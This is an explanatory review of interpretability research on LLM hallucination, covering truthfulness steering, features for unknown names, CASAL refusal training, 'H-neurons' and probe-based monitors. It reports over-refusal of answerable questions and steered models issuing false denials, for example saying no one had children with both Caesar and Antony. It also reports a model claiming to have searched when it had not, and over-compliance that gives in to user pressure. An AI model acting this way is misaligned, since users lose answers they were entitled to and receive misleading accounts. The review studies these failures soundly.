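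TruthfulQA has changed since the first experiments. According to *DISCO* (2025), TruthfulQA's creators have removed outdated questions and now recommend a version with one true and one false answer per question over the original multiple-choice test. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Steering can improve recall outside TruthfulQA, but Simhi and colleagues found only a modest gain, even on a favourable set of questions. All these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

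### What else truthfulness steering changes

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that steering a model towards truthful answers can weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

A method that makes a model favour the facts it has stored may also make it less likely to use new facts or corrections in the prompt. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with in-context editing. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question is what the official language is in the country where the programme's creator's spouse is a citizen. A model that follows the prompt works out that Stan Lee's wife, Joan Lee, is a US citizen and answers "German".

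The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat. For the last column, the prompt included ten worked examples. TruthX is a later steering method that trains a separate network to find a truthful direction.

| Method | True answer ranked first on TruthfulQA | Supported claims in long answers (FActScore) | Answers that follow the new facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 37.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% |
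| ITI | 37.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 32.7% |

TruthX gained nearly 17 points on TruthfulQA but only 1.5 on long answers, and it followed the new facts less than half as often as the unmodified model. ITI and DoLa lost about 14 points on the new facts and improved neither of the other two scores. However, DoLa raised the probability the model assigned to true answers on TruthfulQA from 54.6% to 60.8%, so whether it improves TruthfulQA results depends on the measure.

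With the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, DoLa raised FActScore from 52.5% to 59.8%, but the share of prompts the model answered fell from 77.0% to 55.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from declining the harder prompts, and a comparison at equal coverage would show how much. On LLaMA-33B, by contrast, DoLa made the model decline less often.

The new facts in this test are deliberately false, so a model that still answers that Americans speak English is correct. The same behavior would be harmful if the prompt correctly named Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist and the model still answered "Ilya Sutskever". The questions also take several steps, so a steered model could fail because it reasons less well rather than because it keeps using the old facts. Bi and colleagues found that steering lowered the scores of tokens for the new facts and raised those for the old ones, which suggests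 that the model does favor the old facts. Running the same questions with true facts in the prompt would help show how much each cause contributes.

Truthfulness steering therefore works poorly with in-context editing, which needs the model to give the prompt priority over its weights. The same conflict is likely in any system that retrieves up-to-date documents for the model.

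## Making the model decline when it does not know

A steering vector can't make a model recall a fact it never stored, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. It could still make the model decline to answer, if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Ferrando and colleagues found one such signal in how models process names. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

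### Features for known and unknown names

The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders. A residual stream vector mixes many features together, so its individual numbers mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to translate the vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *a*, nearly all of them zero, and back again:

*a* = *f*(*xE* + *b*)

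*x* ≈ *aD* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and *f* sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

(squared error in the rebuilt *x*) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *a*)

The network therefore has to rebuild the vector from only a few entries, and many entries match a recognisable property. Each entry's row in *D* is a direction *d* in the residual stream. Raising the entry by α changes the rebuilt vector by α*d*, so steering with a feature means adding α*d* to *x*.

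To find features that track familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. In each category, they scored a feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 60% of unknown films and 5% of known ones would score 0.55 for films. They then picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories. They picked a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

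The chosen features work across all four categories but miss many cases. On songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active 76% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B but only 53% of the time in Gemma 2 2B. Also, under the definition used, a player counts as known if the model gets his birthplace and one of his teams right, even if it gets his date of birth wrong. A model that recognises Kalai as a computer scientist could therefore treat the name as known without having learned his birthday.

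### Steering towards and away from a refusal

The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added the unknown-name direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, and refusals rose to nearly 100%. The same steering made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, so steering can override knowledge as well as prevent guessing.

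Raising the known-name feature had the opposite effect in one example. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the steered model invented an answer. Yet across the 100 questions, this steering reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did not reduce them at all. The unknown-name feature had weaker effects in Llama and in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

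The steering strength was about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself, and more is not always better. The paper shows how Gemma 2 2B answered a question about where the player Leo Barnhorst was born:

| Strength α | Content of the response |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 200 | The model has no access to such information |
| 400 | The model found nothing about a player of that name |
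| 500 | He is a professional soccer player |
| 800 | The question must mean "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |

The dataset contains only basketball players, so at a strength of 500 the model replaced one false statement with another. The researchers used strengths from 400 to 550.

In Gemma 2 2B, later attention heads normally copy the answer from the name to the end of the sentence. Raising the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. A model steered this way may decline partly because the fact no longer reaches the point where the answer begins.

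### Declining as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, found by tracing which features contributed to its answers. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and pushes it to say that it lacks the information. Features for known names suppress that group when the question is about Michael Jordan, so the model answers. Nothing suppresses the group for "Michael Batkin", a made-up sportsman, and the model declines.

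On this account, a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. The known-name features may still switch off the default of declining, and the model then gives a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and Claude declined when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The three false dates for Kalai's birthday could have the same cause, although nobody has traced how DeepSeek-V3 produced them.

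The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude said that Michael Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced vague words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and in most of the interventions the researchers had to push features well beyond their ordinary values. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

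### Whether the model relies on these features

Strong enough steering can change a model's behaviour through mechanisms the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B. They used new sets of 400 questions about unknown names and had a language model judge whether Gemma declined to answer each one.

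| Change to the unknown-name feature | Change in responses that decline |
| --- | --- |
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points (33% to 79%) |
| Set to the value the steering reaches, at the name only | +12.0 points |
| Set near the top of its natural range, at the name only | +1.5 points |

The last figure is small enough to be chance. For comparison, a refusal direction tested the same way raised refusals by 29 points while staying within its natural range, so the test can detect an effect.

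The known-name feature did not explain recall either. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an item's common name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the value of the known-name feature recovered none of it.

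Che and Li had more success with a cruder direction, the difference between the average activations for unknown and known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name produced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Copying it the other way removed only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the first intervention produced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%. A difference of averages therefore looks like a better tool than a single feature for making Llama decline.

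### CASAL

If the operator applies a fixed steering vector on every question, the model also declines questions it could have answered. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, developed a three-step method called CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), which trains one layer to steer the model toward answering or declining, depending on the question.

1. **Sort the questions.** The model answers each training question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question is known. If at least seven are wrong, it is unknown. The rest play no part in training.
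2. **Compute the targets.** At a chosen layer, the researchers record the residual stream vector at the last token of every question. They subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones to get a direction *v*. Each unknown question with vector *x* gets the target *x* + α*v*, and each known question gets *x* − α*v*.
3. **Train the layer.** They adjust weights in that layer alone to minimise the squared distance between its output and the targets, then put the new weights back into the model.

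For Llama 3.1 8B, the method used layer 16 of 32 and α = 4. Suppose that along *v*, known questions average 1 and unknown questions average 3, a difference of 2. The target for an unknown question at 3 is 3 + 4 × 2 = 11, and the target for a known question at 1 is 1 − 4 × 2 = −7. The gap grows from 2 to 18, so the original layers after this one receive a much clearer signal about whether to answer.

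Because users' questions don't come with labels, as the training data does, the layer has to learn from its input alone which questions to push towards a refusal. This ability is CASAL's main advantage over ordinary steering. Adding a fixed vector instead reduced accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, whereas accuracy with CASAL stayed above 80%. The comparison somewhat favours CASAL, because the CASAL figure is for the middle layers, where both methods reduced false answers most.

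CASAL also needs little computation and data for training. The loss depends on one layer and one token, so training doesn't require running the rest of the model or generating answers. The researchers estimate that this takes less than a thirtieth as much computation per token as fine-tuning with LoRA. With 640 training examples, CASAL did at least as well as three standard fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

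### What CASAL gains and loses

Yang and colleagues report that hallucination, by which they mean the share of unknown questions that the model attempts, fell by about 30 to 40%. The model's general ability barely changed. Its accuracy stayed at 68.0% on the exam questions in MMLU and fell from 77.5% to 77.0% on a set of school mathematics problems.

There was a cost on questions the model could already answer. Accuracy on known PopQA questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. On TriviaQA it held at about 95%, and on EntityQA, a dataset built from Ferrando and colleagues' names, it rose slightly from 88.6% to 89.9%. But in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another, TriviaQA accuracy fell too:

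| | PopQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown questions attempted | 74.4% → 23.4% | 50.7% → 32.4% |
| Known questions answered correctly | 91.1% → 84.3% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| Known questions declined | 18.2% → 19.1% | 7.9% → 11.7% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many known and unknown questions people ask. Llama 3.1 8B knows the answers to 3,565 of the obscure questions in PopQA and does not know the answers to 9,931. Applying the percentages to those totals gives about 5,060 fewer attempts at unknown questions and 240 fewer right answers to known ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. In the part of TriviaQA used for testing, which contains more ordinary trivia, the model knows the answers to 51,862 questions and does not know the answers to 18,803. The same calculation there gives about 3,440 fewer attempts and 2,980 fewer right answers, a ratio close to 1 to 1.

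Given enough data, the standard fine-tuning methods reached similar results. In the second experiment, models trained with them still attempted 24% to 25% of unknown PopQA questions and 33% to 35% of unknown TriviaQA questions. Reading the signal from the activations makes training more efficient, but it does not seem to make the model much better at telling which questions to answer and which to decline.

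In one result that looks especially strong, the model attempted 11.7% of unknown EntityQA questions after training on TriviaQA alone, down from a reported 50.7%. However, that 50.7% and the starting accuracy on known EntityQA questions both match the TriviaQA figures to two decimal places, and the paper gives a different starting accuracy for EntityQA elsewhere. Both figures may be copying errors, in which case the true improvement is unknown.

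The scoring adds more uncertainty. The researchers count a response as declining if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, and as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere. On known PopQA questions, the unmodified model was scored as correct 91.1% of the time and as declining 18.2% of the time. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its responses were counted as both.

The same rule can count a response as a refusal even when it contains a false statement. When asked for the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, the trained model once replied that it had no information on him, then described a Duke of Nemours who lived from 1868 to 1926 and appears to be invented. This counts as a refusal because the response contains "do not have". The rule also misses some refusals, because the printed list of refusal phrases omits "unable to verify", which the trained model often writes.

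### Whether a refusal is worth having

CASAL adds no facts to the model, so it produces new correct answers only by accident. Its main metric would not count them anyway, because it treats every attempt to answer an unknown question as a hallucination, even when the answer is correct. One could object that the method only hides the model's ignorance. A user who asks for Kalai's birthday still doesn't get it, and a company could advertise fewer hallucinations when its product just answers fewer questions.

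A confident wrong date does more harm than "I don't know" because it gives the user no reason to look the date up. Yang and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could also use a refusal as a cue to search the web, which would turn some refusals into right answers.

Losing some right answers is justified when the refusals fall mostly on answers that would have been wrong. On PopQA, giving up one right answer to avoid about 20 doubtful ones is worthwhile under almost any scoring rule. On TriviaQA, the trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly as large as the credit for a right one. Even this estimate favors CASAL, because it treats every avoided attempt as wrong, and some would have been right.

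A better objection is that CASAL can also hide knowledge. It labels a question "unknown" when the model fails it as worded, even if the model has stored the answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B had stored about half of the facts it could not produce reliably, and rephrasing produced a right answer to many of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B first got wrong. A model trained to decline all such questions may stop recalling facts it has stored. The loss could be larger in leading models, which fail mostly because they can't recall stored facts, and can often recall them by reasoning first. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and left reasoning models to future work.

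Prompting is a much simpler alternative to CASAL. Kim and colleagues got large reductions in persistent errors just by telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In the main results, CASAL is compared with other kinds of training but not with such an instruction, so it is unclear how much the training adds beyond the instruction.

### Questions in the uncertain middle

Training excludes questions the model got right four, five or six times out of ten. These make up 5% of PopQA, 7% of TriviaQA and 3% of EntityQA for Llama 3.1 8B. The main results also exclude them, although they are the questions where choosing between answering and declining is hardest.

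Whether the model should answer these questions depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, it should answer them all, and with a penalty of three points, it should decline them all. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only those it has more than a 50% chance of getting right, a threshold in the middle of the gap between the cut-offs. CASAL's training does not account for the penalty, but a developer could do so by moving the cut-offs, for example by labelling a question known only if at least eight out of ten answers are right.

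The trained model's behaviour on these questions is hard to predict. The layer has learned to amplify small differences, so the model could answer one question and decline another even when the layer's inputs for the two are almost the same. Yang and colleagues tried cut-offs from three to eight, including five, at which every question gets a label, and report that the method worked throughout. But they report averages over all known and all unknown questions, which a few per cent of difficult cases would hardly change.

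Ten samples are also too few to sort borderline questions reliably. If the model gets a question right half the time, it has a 17% chance of giving at least seven right answers and the same chance of giving at least seven wrong ones. About a third of such questions would therefore enter the training data with a label decided by chance. There are probably more borderline questions than the counts suggest, because all ten attempts use the same wording.

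### Over-refusal and false denials

Steering a model towards a refusal can produce false replies to questions it can answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, to which the answer is Cleopatra. With an abstention direction added, Llama 3.1 replied that there is no record of any such person, and Qwen 3.5 replied that the question has a false premise. Gemma 3 called it a trick question and said that neither man had children.

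Each of these replies is a new false statement rather than an honest "I don't know", yet a test that checked only for refusals could count it as a success. CASAL's refusals can also be misleading, in a milder way. When asked about the real film *Pauline and Paulette*, the trained model often responded that it could not find any information, although it had not searched for any.

Over-refusal also appeared when Yang and colleagues applied CASAL to a model that answers questions about pictures. The refusal rate rose from 14% to 25% on photographs of dishes the model could identify, while attempts to answer fell from 72% to 33% on unfamiliar dishes.

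Another risk is that models represent "I don't know" and refusals of harmful requests in similar ways. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one request for something unknowable, one for something harmful, and an acceptable version of each. In all six models tested, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were strongly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 would mean identical). *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds partly shared directions and extends the comparison to ambiguous questions.

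The order of training also matters. When Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second, general ability and the number of correct answers fell substantially. The opposite order preserved both. Outside researchers usually start from a released chat model, which has already had safety training, so they have to use the worse order. CASAL's steady MMLU score suggests that they can avoid the damage, at least with a small change to a single layer.

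Measuring over-refusal properly requires knowing how the model would have answered if it had not refused. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) scores refusals by precision, the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. Its unanswerable questions involve false premises or invented things, so the same label applies to every model. That works for a question about a nonexistent film, but Kalai's birthday is a real date that some models can't give correctly. This scoring counts against those models when they decline to guess it.

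*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) avoids the problem by testing the model in two passes. The first pass lets the model decline questions, and the second repeats the declined questions with an instruction to answer every one. A refusal counts as justified if the forced answer is wrong and as an over-refusal if it is right. For a model trained with CASAL, the second pass would have to use the original model, because the new weights may have made the answer harder to recall.

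Over-refusal would also be easier to control if the developer could adjust how readily a trained model declines. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses a few dozen internal components to estimate whether a question is answerable, and makes the model decline when the estimate falls below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on held-out questions and can lower it if the model declines too many questions it would have answered correctly.

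## Suppressing neurons that predict hallucination

A developer who could find the neurons that make a model give false answers could switch them off without retraining the model or knowing the right answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in the MLP layers of six open models and found small sets of neurons that predict false answers fairly well. In most experiments so far, however, switching such neurons off has not made answers more accurate.

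### Finding the neurons

The researchers asked each model TriviaQA questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, leaving out questions it declined. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the model's answer.

They measured each neuron's activity with a score called CETT. A neuron *j* in an MLP layer has an activation *z*ⱼ and a stored vector *w*ⱼ, and it adds *z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ to the layer's output *m*. Its score compares the lengths of the two vectors:

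CETTⱼ = ‖*z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*m*‖

A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 20 scores 0.05. The score is only roughly the neuron's share of the output, because vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out, so the scores in a layer can add up to more than 1. The score also ignores direction, so it can't show whether a neuron pushed the model towards the wrong answer or away from it.

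Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the answer words, and separately over the rest of the response. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, minimising

(prediction error) + λ × Σ|θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight the classifier gives to neuron *j*. The second term, known as an L1 penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-neurons. They make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B.

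The classifiers' accuracy on new TriviaQA responses, half of them false, ranged from 70% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 84% (Gemma 3 27B). Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons were 56% to 68% accurate. On biomedical questions, accuracy was 66% to 76%. On questions about invented things, such as a fictional medicine, it ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B down to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, for which the random-neuron classifier was more accurate.

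The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, before the training that turns them into chatbots. Gao and colleagues take this as support for Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining. The result shows that the signal exists before chatbot training, but not that it causes wrong answers, since a signal that merely accompanies them could appear just as early.

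### What scaling the neurons changes

To see what the H-neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, where 0 switches the neurons off. They then measured how often the models went along with something they should have resisted.

| Test | What counts as going along |
| --- | --- |
| False premise | Answering a question about cats' feathers without pointing out that cats have none |
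| Misleading context | Adopting a made-up fact from a passage in the prompt |
| User pressure | Dropping a right answer after the user doubts it |
| Harmful request | Giving harmful information |

These rates generally rose with the scaling factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 3 4B, where giving in to user pressure first rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety, and that false answers are one result of it.

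None of these tests measures whether a model recalls more facts. A model that stops describing cats' feathers has improved, but it may still get Adam Kalai's birthday wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is "insufficient for effective control". They also chose the penalty λ partly so that the models still did well on TriviaQA with the neurons switched off, which favours neurons that a model can do without.

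The misleading-context result is also less clearly an improvement than the others. It was measured on FaithEval, which normally counts following the passage as correct. As with truthfulness steering, a model that resists false passages may also ignore true ones.

*Progress — March 16–25* (2026), a project report, describes an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B that added a needed control, random sets of neurons. With 38 H-neurons switched off, the model followed the misleading passage in 64.2% of 1,000 cases, and with the neurons at triple strength it did so in 70.5%. Eight random sets of 38 neurons left the rate at about 66% in both conditions. The effect is therefore specific to the chosen neurons, but most of it comes from amplifying them, since switching them off lowered the rate by only about two points. In 862 of the 1,000 cases, no setting changed the outcome. Acceptance of false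 premises also rose by 4.8 points between switching the H-neurons off and tripling their strength, with no such trend for random neurons.

### How well detection carries over

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained a separate classifier for each of six domains: general trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the average AUROC was 0.783 on new questions from the same domain and 0.563 on questions from another. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, at about 0.7. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement, far below chance, so the activity that signalled wrong answers about code tended to signal right answers about moral judgement.

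Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination has different mechanisms in different domains, but their domains differ in task as well as subject. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task is to spot security flaws. A model that gets these wrong has misjudged something rather than failed to recall a fact.

The signal carries over better between sets of factual questions. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained a classifier for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Natural Questions. Classifiers trained on the other two sets also did better than chance on every set, though sometimes only slightly.

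In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied three medical models and one general model on four sets of medical questions. Their probes read neurons in a single layer just before the answer began, and detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Choosing the neurons carefully helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50 of them. With 300 or more, randomly chosen neurons worked about as well.

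The researchers conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons. But part of the result may come from their pooling of four question sets that differ greatly in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA got about 75% of one set wrong and 7% of another, so a probe could score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The last column shows the AUROC from ranking questions only by their set's error rate, calculated from the paper's counts.

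| Model | Chosen neurons | 500 random neurons | Question set alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

The probes for PMC-LLaMA and Meditron add little to this, scoring only 0.55 to 0.58 within either of the two sets of medical exam questions. The signal for Llama is real, since its probes scored at least 0.77 within every set. Random neurons should recognise a question set well, because question format probably affects activity throughout a layer.

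H-neuron classifiers have a similar weakness. In the Gemma replication, the neurons' scores over a whole response reflected its length at least 3.7 times more strongly than whether it was true. Gao and colleagues focus on the answer words, which should reduce this problem, but false answers may still differ from true ones in length or form.

### Whether suppression corrects answers

Vaddi and Vaddi switched off each domain's H-neurons in three models and tested the models on 200 new questions per domain. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.0019 (*p* = 0.316), or about seven extra errors in 3,600 answers. Tripling the neurons' activity lowered the share by 0.0006, and neither change was statistically significant.

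Vankadaru and colleagues steered the models at the layer where detection worked best. Targeting the chosen neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, and targeting random neurons changed it by 0.008. The difference of 0.0042 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, and targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 pairs of model and question set. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting an effect. On the easiest question set, for example, Llama made only 89 errors, so about 18 would have been in the fifth of the data used for testing.

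Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect, but in the wrong direction. The table shows the share of right answers.

| | Neurons off | Unmodified | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B on BioASQ (7 neurons) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues describe this as confirming that the neurons have causal control, which may be true in a narrow sense. If the neurons caused false answers, though, switching them off should have raised accuracy, but both switching them off and doubling them lowered it. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by more than half as much. The significance test compares suppression with the unmodified model (*p* < 0.001), not with the random neurons. Cavus and colleagues also did not check whether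 suppression damaged the model's general ability, which they call the most important follow-up.

Suppression has produced its best result on invented citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* used CETT to find a separate set of neurons in Qwen2.5 32B for errors in each of five parts of a reference. Switching off the 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. For the other three parts, switching off each part's own neurons barely changed accuracy on identifiers (+0.6 points) and lowered it on years (−2.0) and venues (−6.1). The average gain across the five parts was about one point.

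Switching off random neurons cut correct titles to 59.9%, which makes the paper's comparison with them look better, though the difference is not quite significant (*p* = 0.062). A drop that large is surprising for a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million, and random sets had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. Each condition involved only about 100 references, and the model wrote new ones each time, so a small disturbance may lead it to cite different papers, some easier to get right than others. Asking for the details of a fixed list of papers would remove this source of noise.

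Steering along a probe's direction, instead of scaling single neurons, has also failed. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried it on seven models with up to 7 billion weights, at six strengths each, and did not correct a single TriviaQA error. This result is suspicious because Qwen2.5 7B had missed about 180 of the 500 questions, and six different disturbances would normally correct at least one of those answers by luck. The steering was applied at only one layer and one position, so it may have been too weak to change much. The later project page *Detection Is Not Enough* reports that ITI, which steers attention heads, lowered accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions by 5.8 points.

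### How a signal can be readable but useless as a lever

One reason is how the classifier chooses neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives an L1 penalty of |1| + |0| = 1, and splitting it evenly gives the same penalty, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Real neurons are never quite identical, so chance variation in the training sample determines which one stays. The other gets a weight of zero even though it carries the same information.

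The classifier often seems to leave out neurons that closely track the ones it selects. In Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled TriviaQA data, the sets shared roughly 60 to 70% of their neurons. They also tried a penalty on squared weights, which favors spreading weight over similar neurons (splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two neurons lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5). At most a quarter of the original H-neurons then ranked near the top. In the replication with 38 neurons, the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the set under a stricter penalty. With a looser penalty, the set grew to 219 neurons and accuracy rose from about 76.5% to 80.5%.

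Redundancy limits the effect of suppressing neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons all become more active when the model is uncertain, and later layers respond to their total activity. A classifier can detect the uncertainty from ten of them, but switching those ten off lowers the total by only 1%.

The signal may also be a by-product of the error. If a model has not stored Kalai's birthday, that gap could both lead it to guess a date and activate neurons that register a weak match. Switching those neurons off would remove the signal but leave the guess. This is a serious possibility because Gao and colleagues measured activity at the answer words, when at least the first was already in the text. Some H-neurons may therefore be reacting to a wrong answer that the model has just written. Such a reaction can't be the whole explanation, because Vankadaru's and Roy's probes found a signal before the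 answer began, but an early signal can also be a by-product.

In the Gemma replication, sparse autoencoder features detected false answers as well as the H-neurons did (an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.843). But scaling the features changed how often the model followed misleading passages by less than 0.2 points per unit, compared with 2.1 for the H-neurons. Detection accuracy therefore gives little guidance on which of them to scale to change the model's behavior.

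### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues and the Gemma replication counted how often a model went along with a bad prompt, while the other studies of H-neurons counted right or wrong answers. Suppressing these neurons could easily make a model slightly more resistant to bad prompts without helping it recall facts.

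Suppressing the neurons could lower measured accuracy by making Gemma decline more questions, because Cavus and colleagues' grader marks a refusal as incorrect. This would look like a loss of knowledge. The 2.4-point drop they report might come from new false answers or from correct answers replaced by "I don't know". Counting the two separately would show how much each contributed, and would take little work, perhaps without running the model again.

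The studies also label hallucinations differently. Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on answers that were wrong ten times out of ten, many of which probably reflect facts the model never stored. Suppressing neurons could at best make the model decline such questions, but the training data contained no refusals, so the classifier was never trained to distinguish answering from declining. Cavus and colleagues counted a question as hallucinated if the model declined it ten times, so some of the neurons they identified may signal caution. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled single answers, including ones that were wrong by chance.

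The number of neurons may also matter. Cavus and colleagues switched off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the replication scaled 38 in the same model. If many neurons carry the same signal, both sets are too small to show the effect of the whole group.

### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would switch off progressively larger groups of neurons, starting with the H-neurons and adding those that correlate most strongly with them, up to several thousand. Each group would need a random control group matched by layer and average CETT score, because switching off very active neurons does more damage whatever they represent.

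The questions should cover facts the model has stored but fails to recall, facts it has not stored, and invented things. Calderon and colleagues' priming tasks can identify the first kind. For every question, the researchers would record whether the answer changed between right, wrong and declined. The main explanations predict different results.

| If the neurons … | Then, beyond the effect of the random groups … |
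| --- | --- |
| interfere with recall, with many backups | wrong answers become right as the group grows, mainly for stored facts |
| make the model too willing to answer | wrong answers become refusals, along with some right ones |
| only register an error | right, wrong and declined answers stay the same, however large the group |

Switching off thousands of neurons would put the model in a state it never normally reaches. A second version of the test could avoid this by copying the neurons' activity from questions the model answers correctly into similar questions it gets wrong, as Che and Li did with the features for unknown names. The copying would have to happen before the model produces the first word of its answer, since a later change could not affect how the answer begins.

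## Using internal warning signals to trigger and train corrections

Switching off neurons that predict false answers has mostly failed to correct those answers, but the neurons' activity can still be used to detect likely errors. A monitor checks the activations while the model writes and flags doubtful claims. A separate step must then correct them, for example by having the model recheck the claim or by using a search engine.

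### Flagging invented details as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor for long answers, which often mix true and invented details. They expanded the LongFact question set about tenfold into LongFact++, which covers medicine, court cases, famous people and academic citations. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and similar details in each answer and used web search to label them as supported or not.

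The monitor is a linear probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented detail:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

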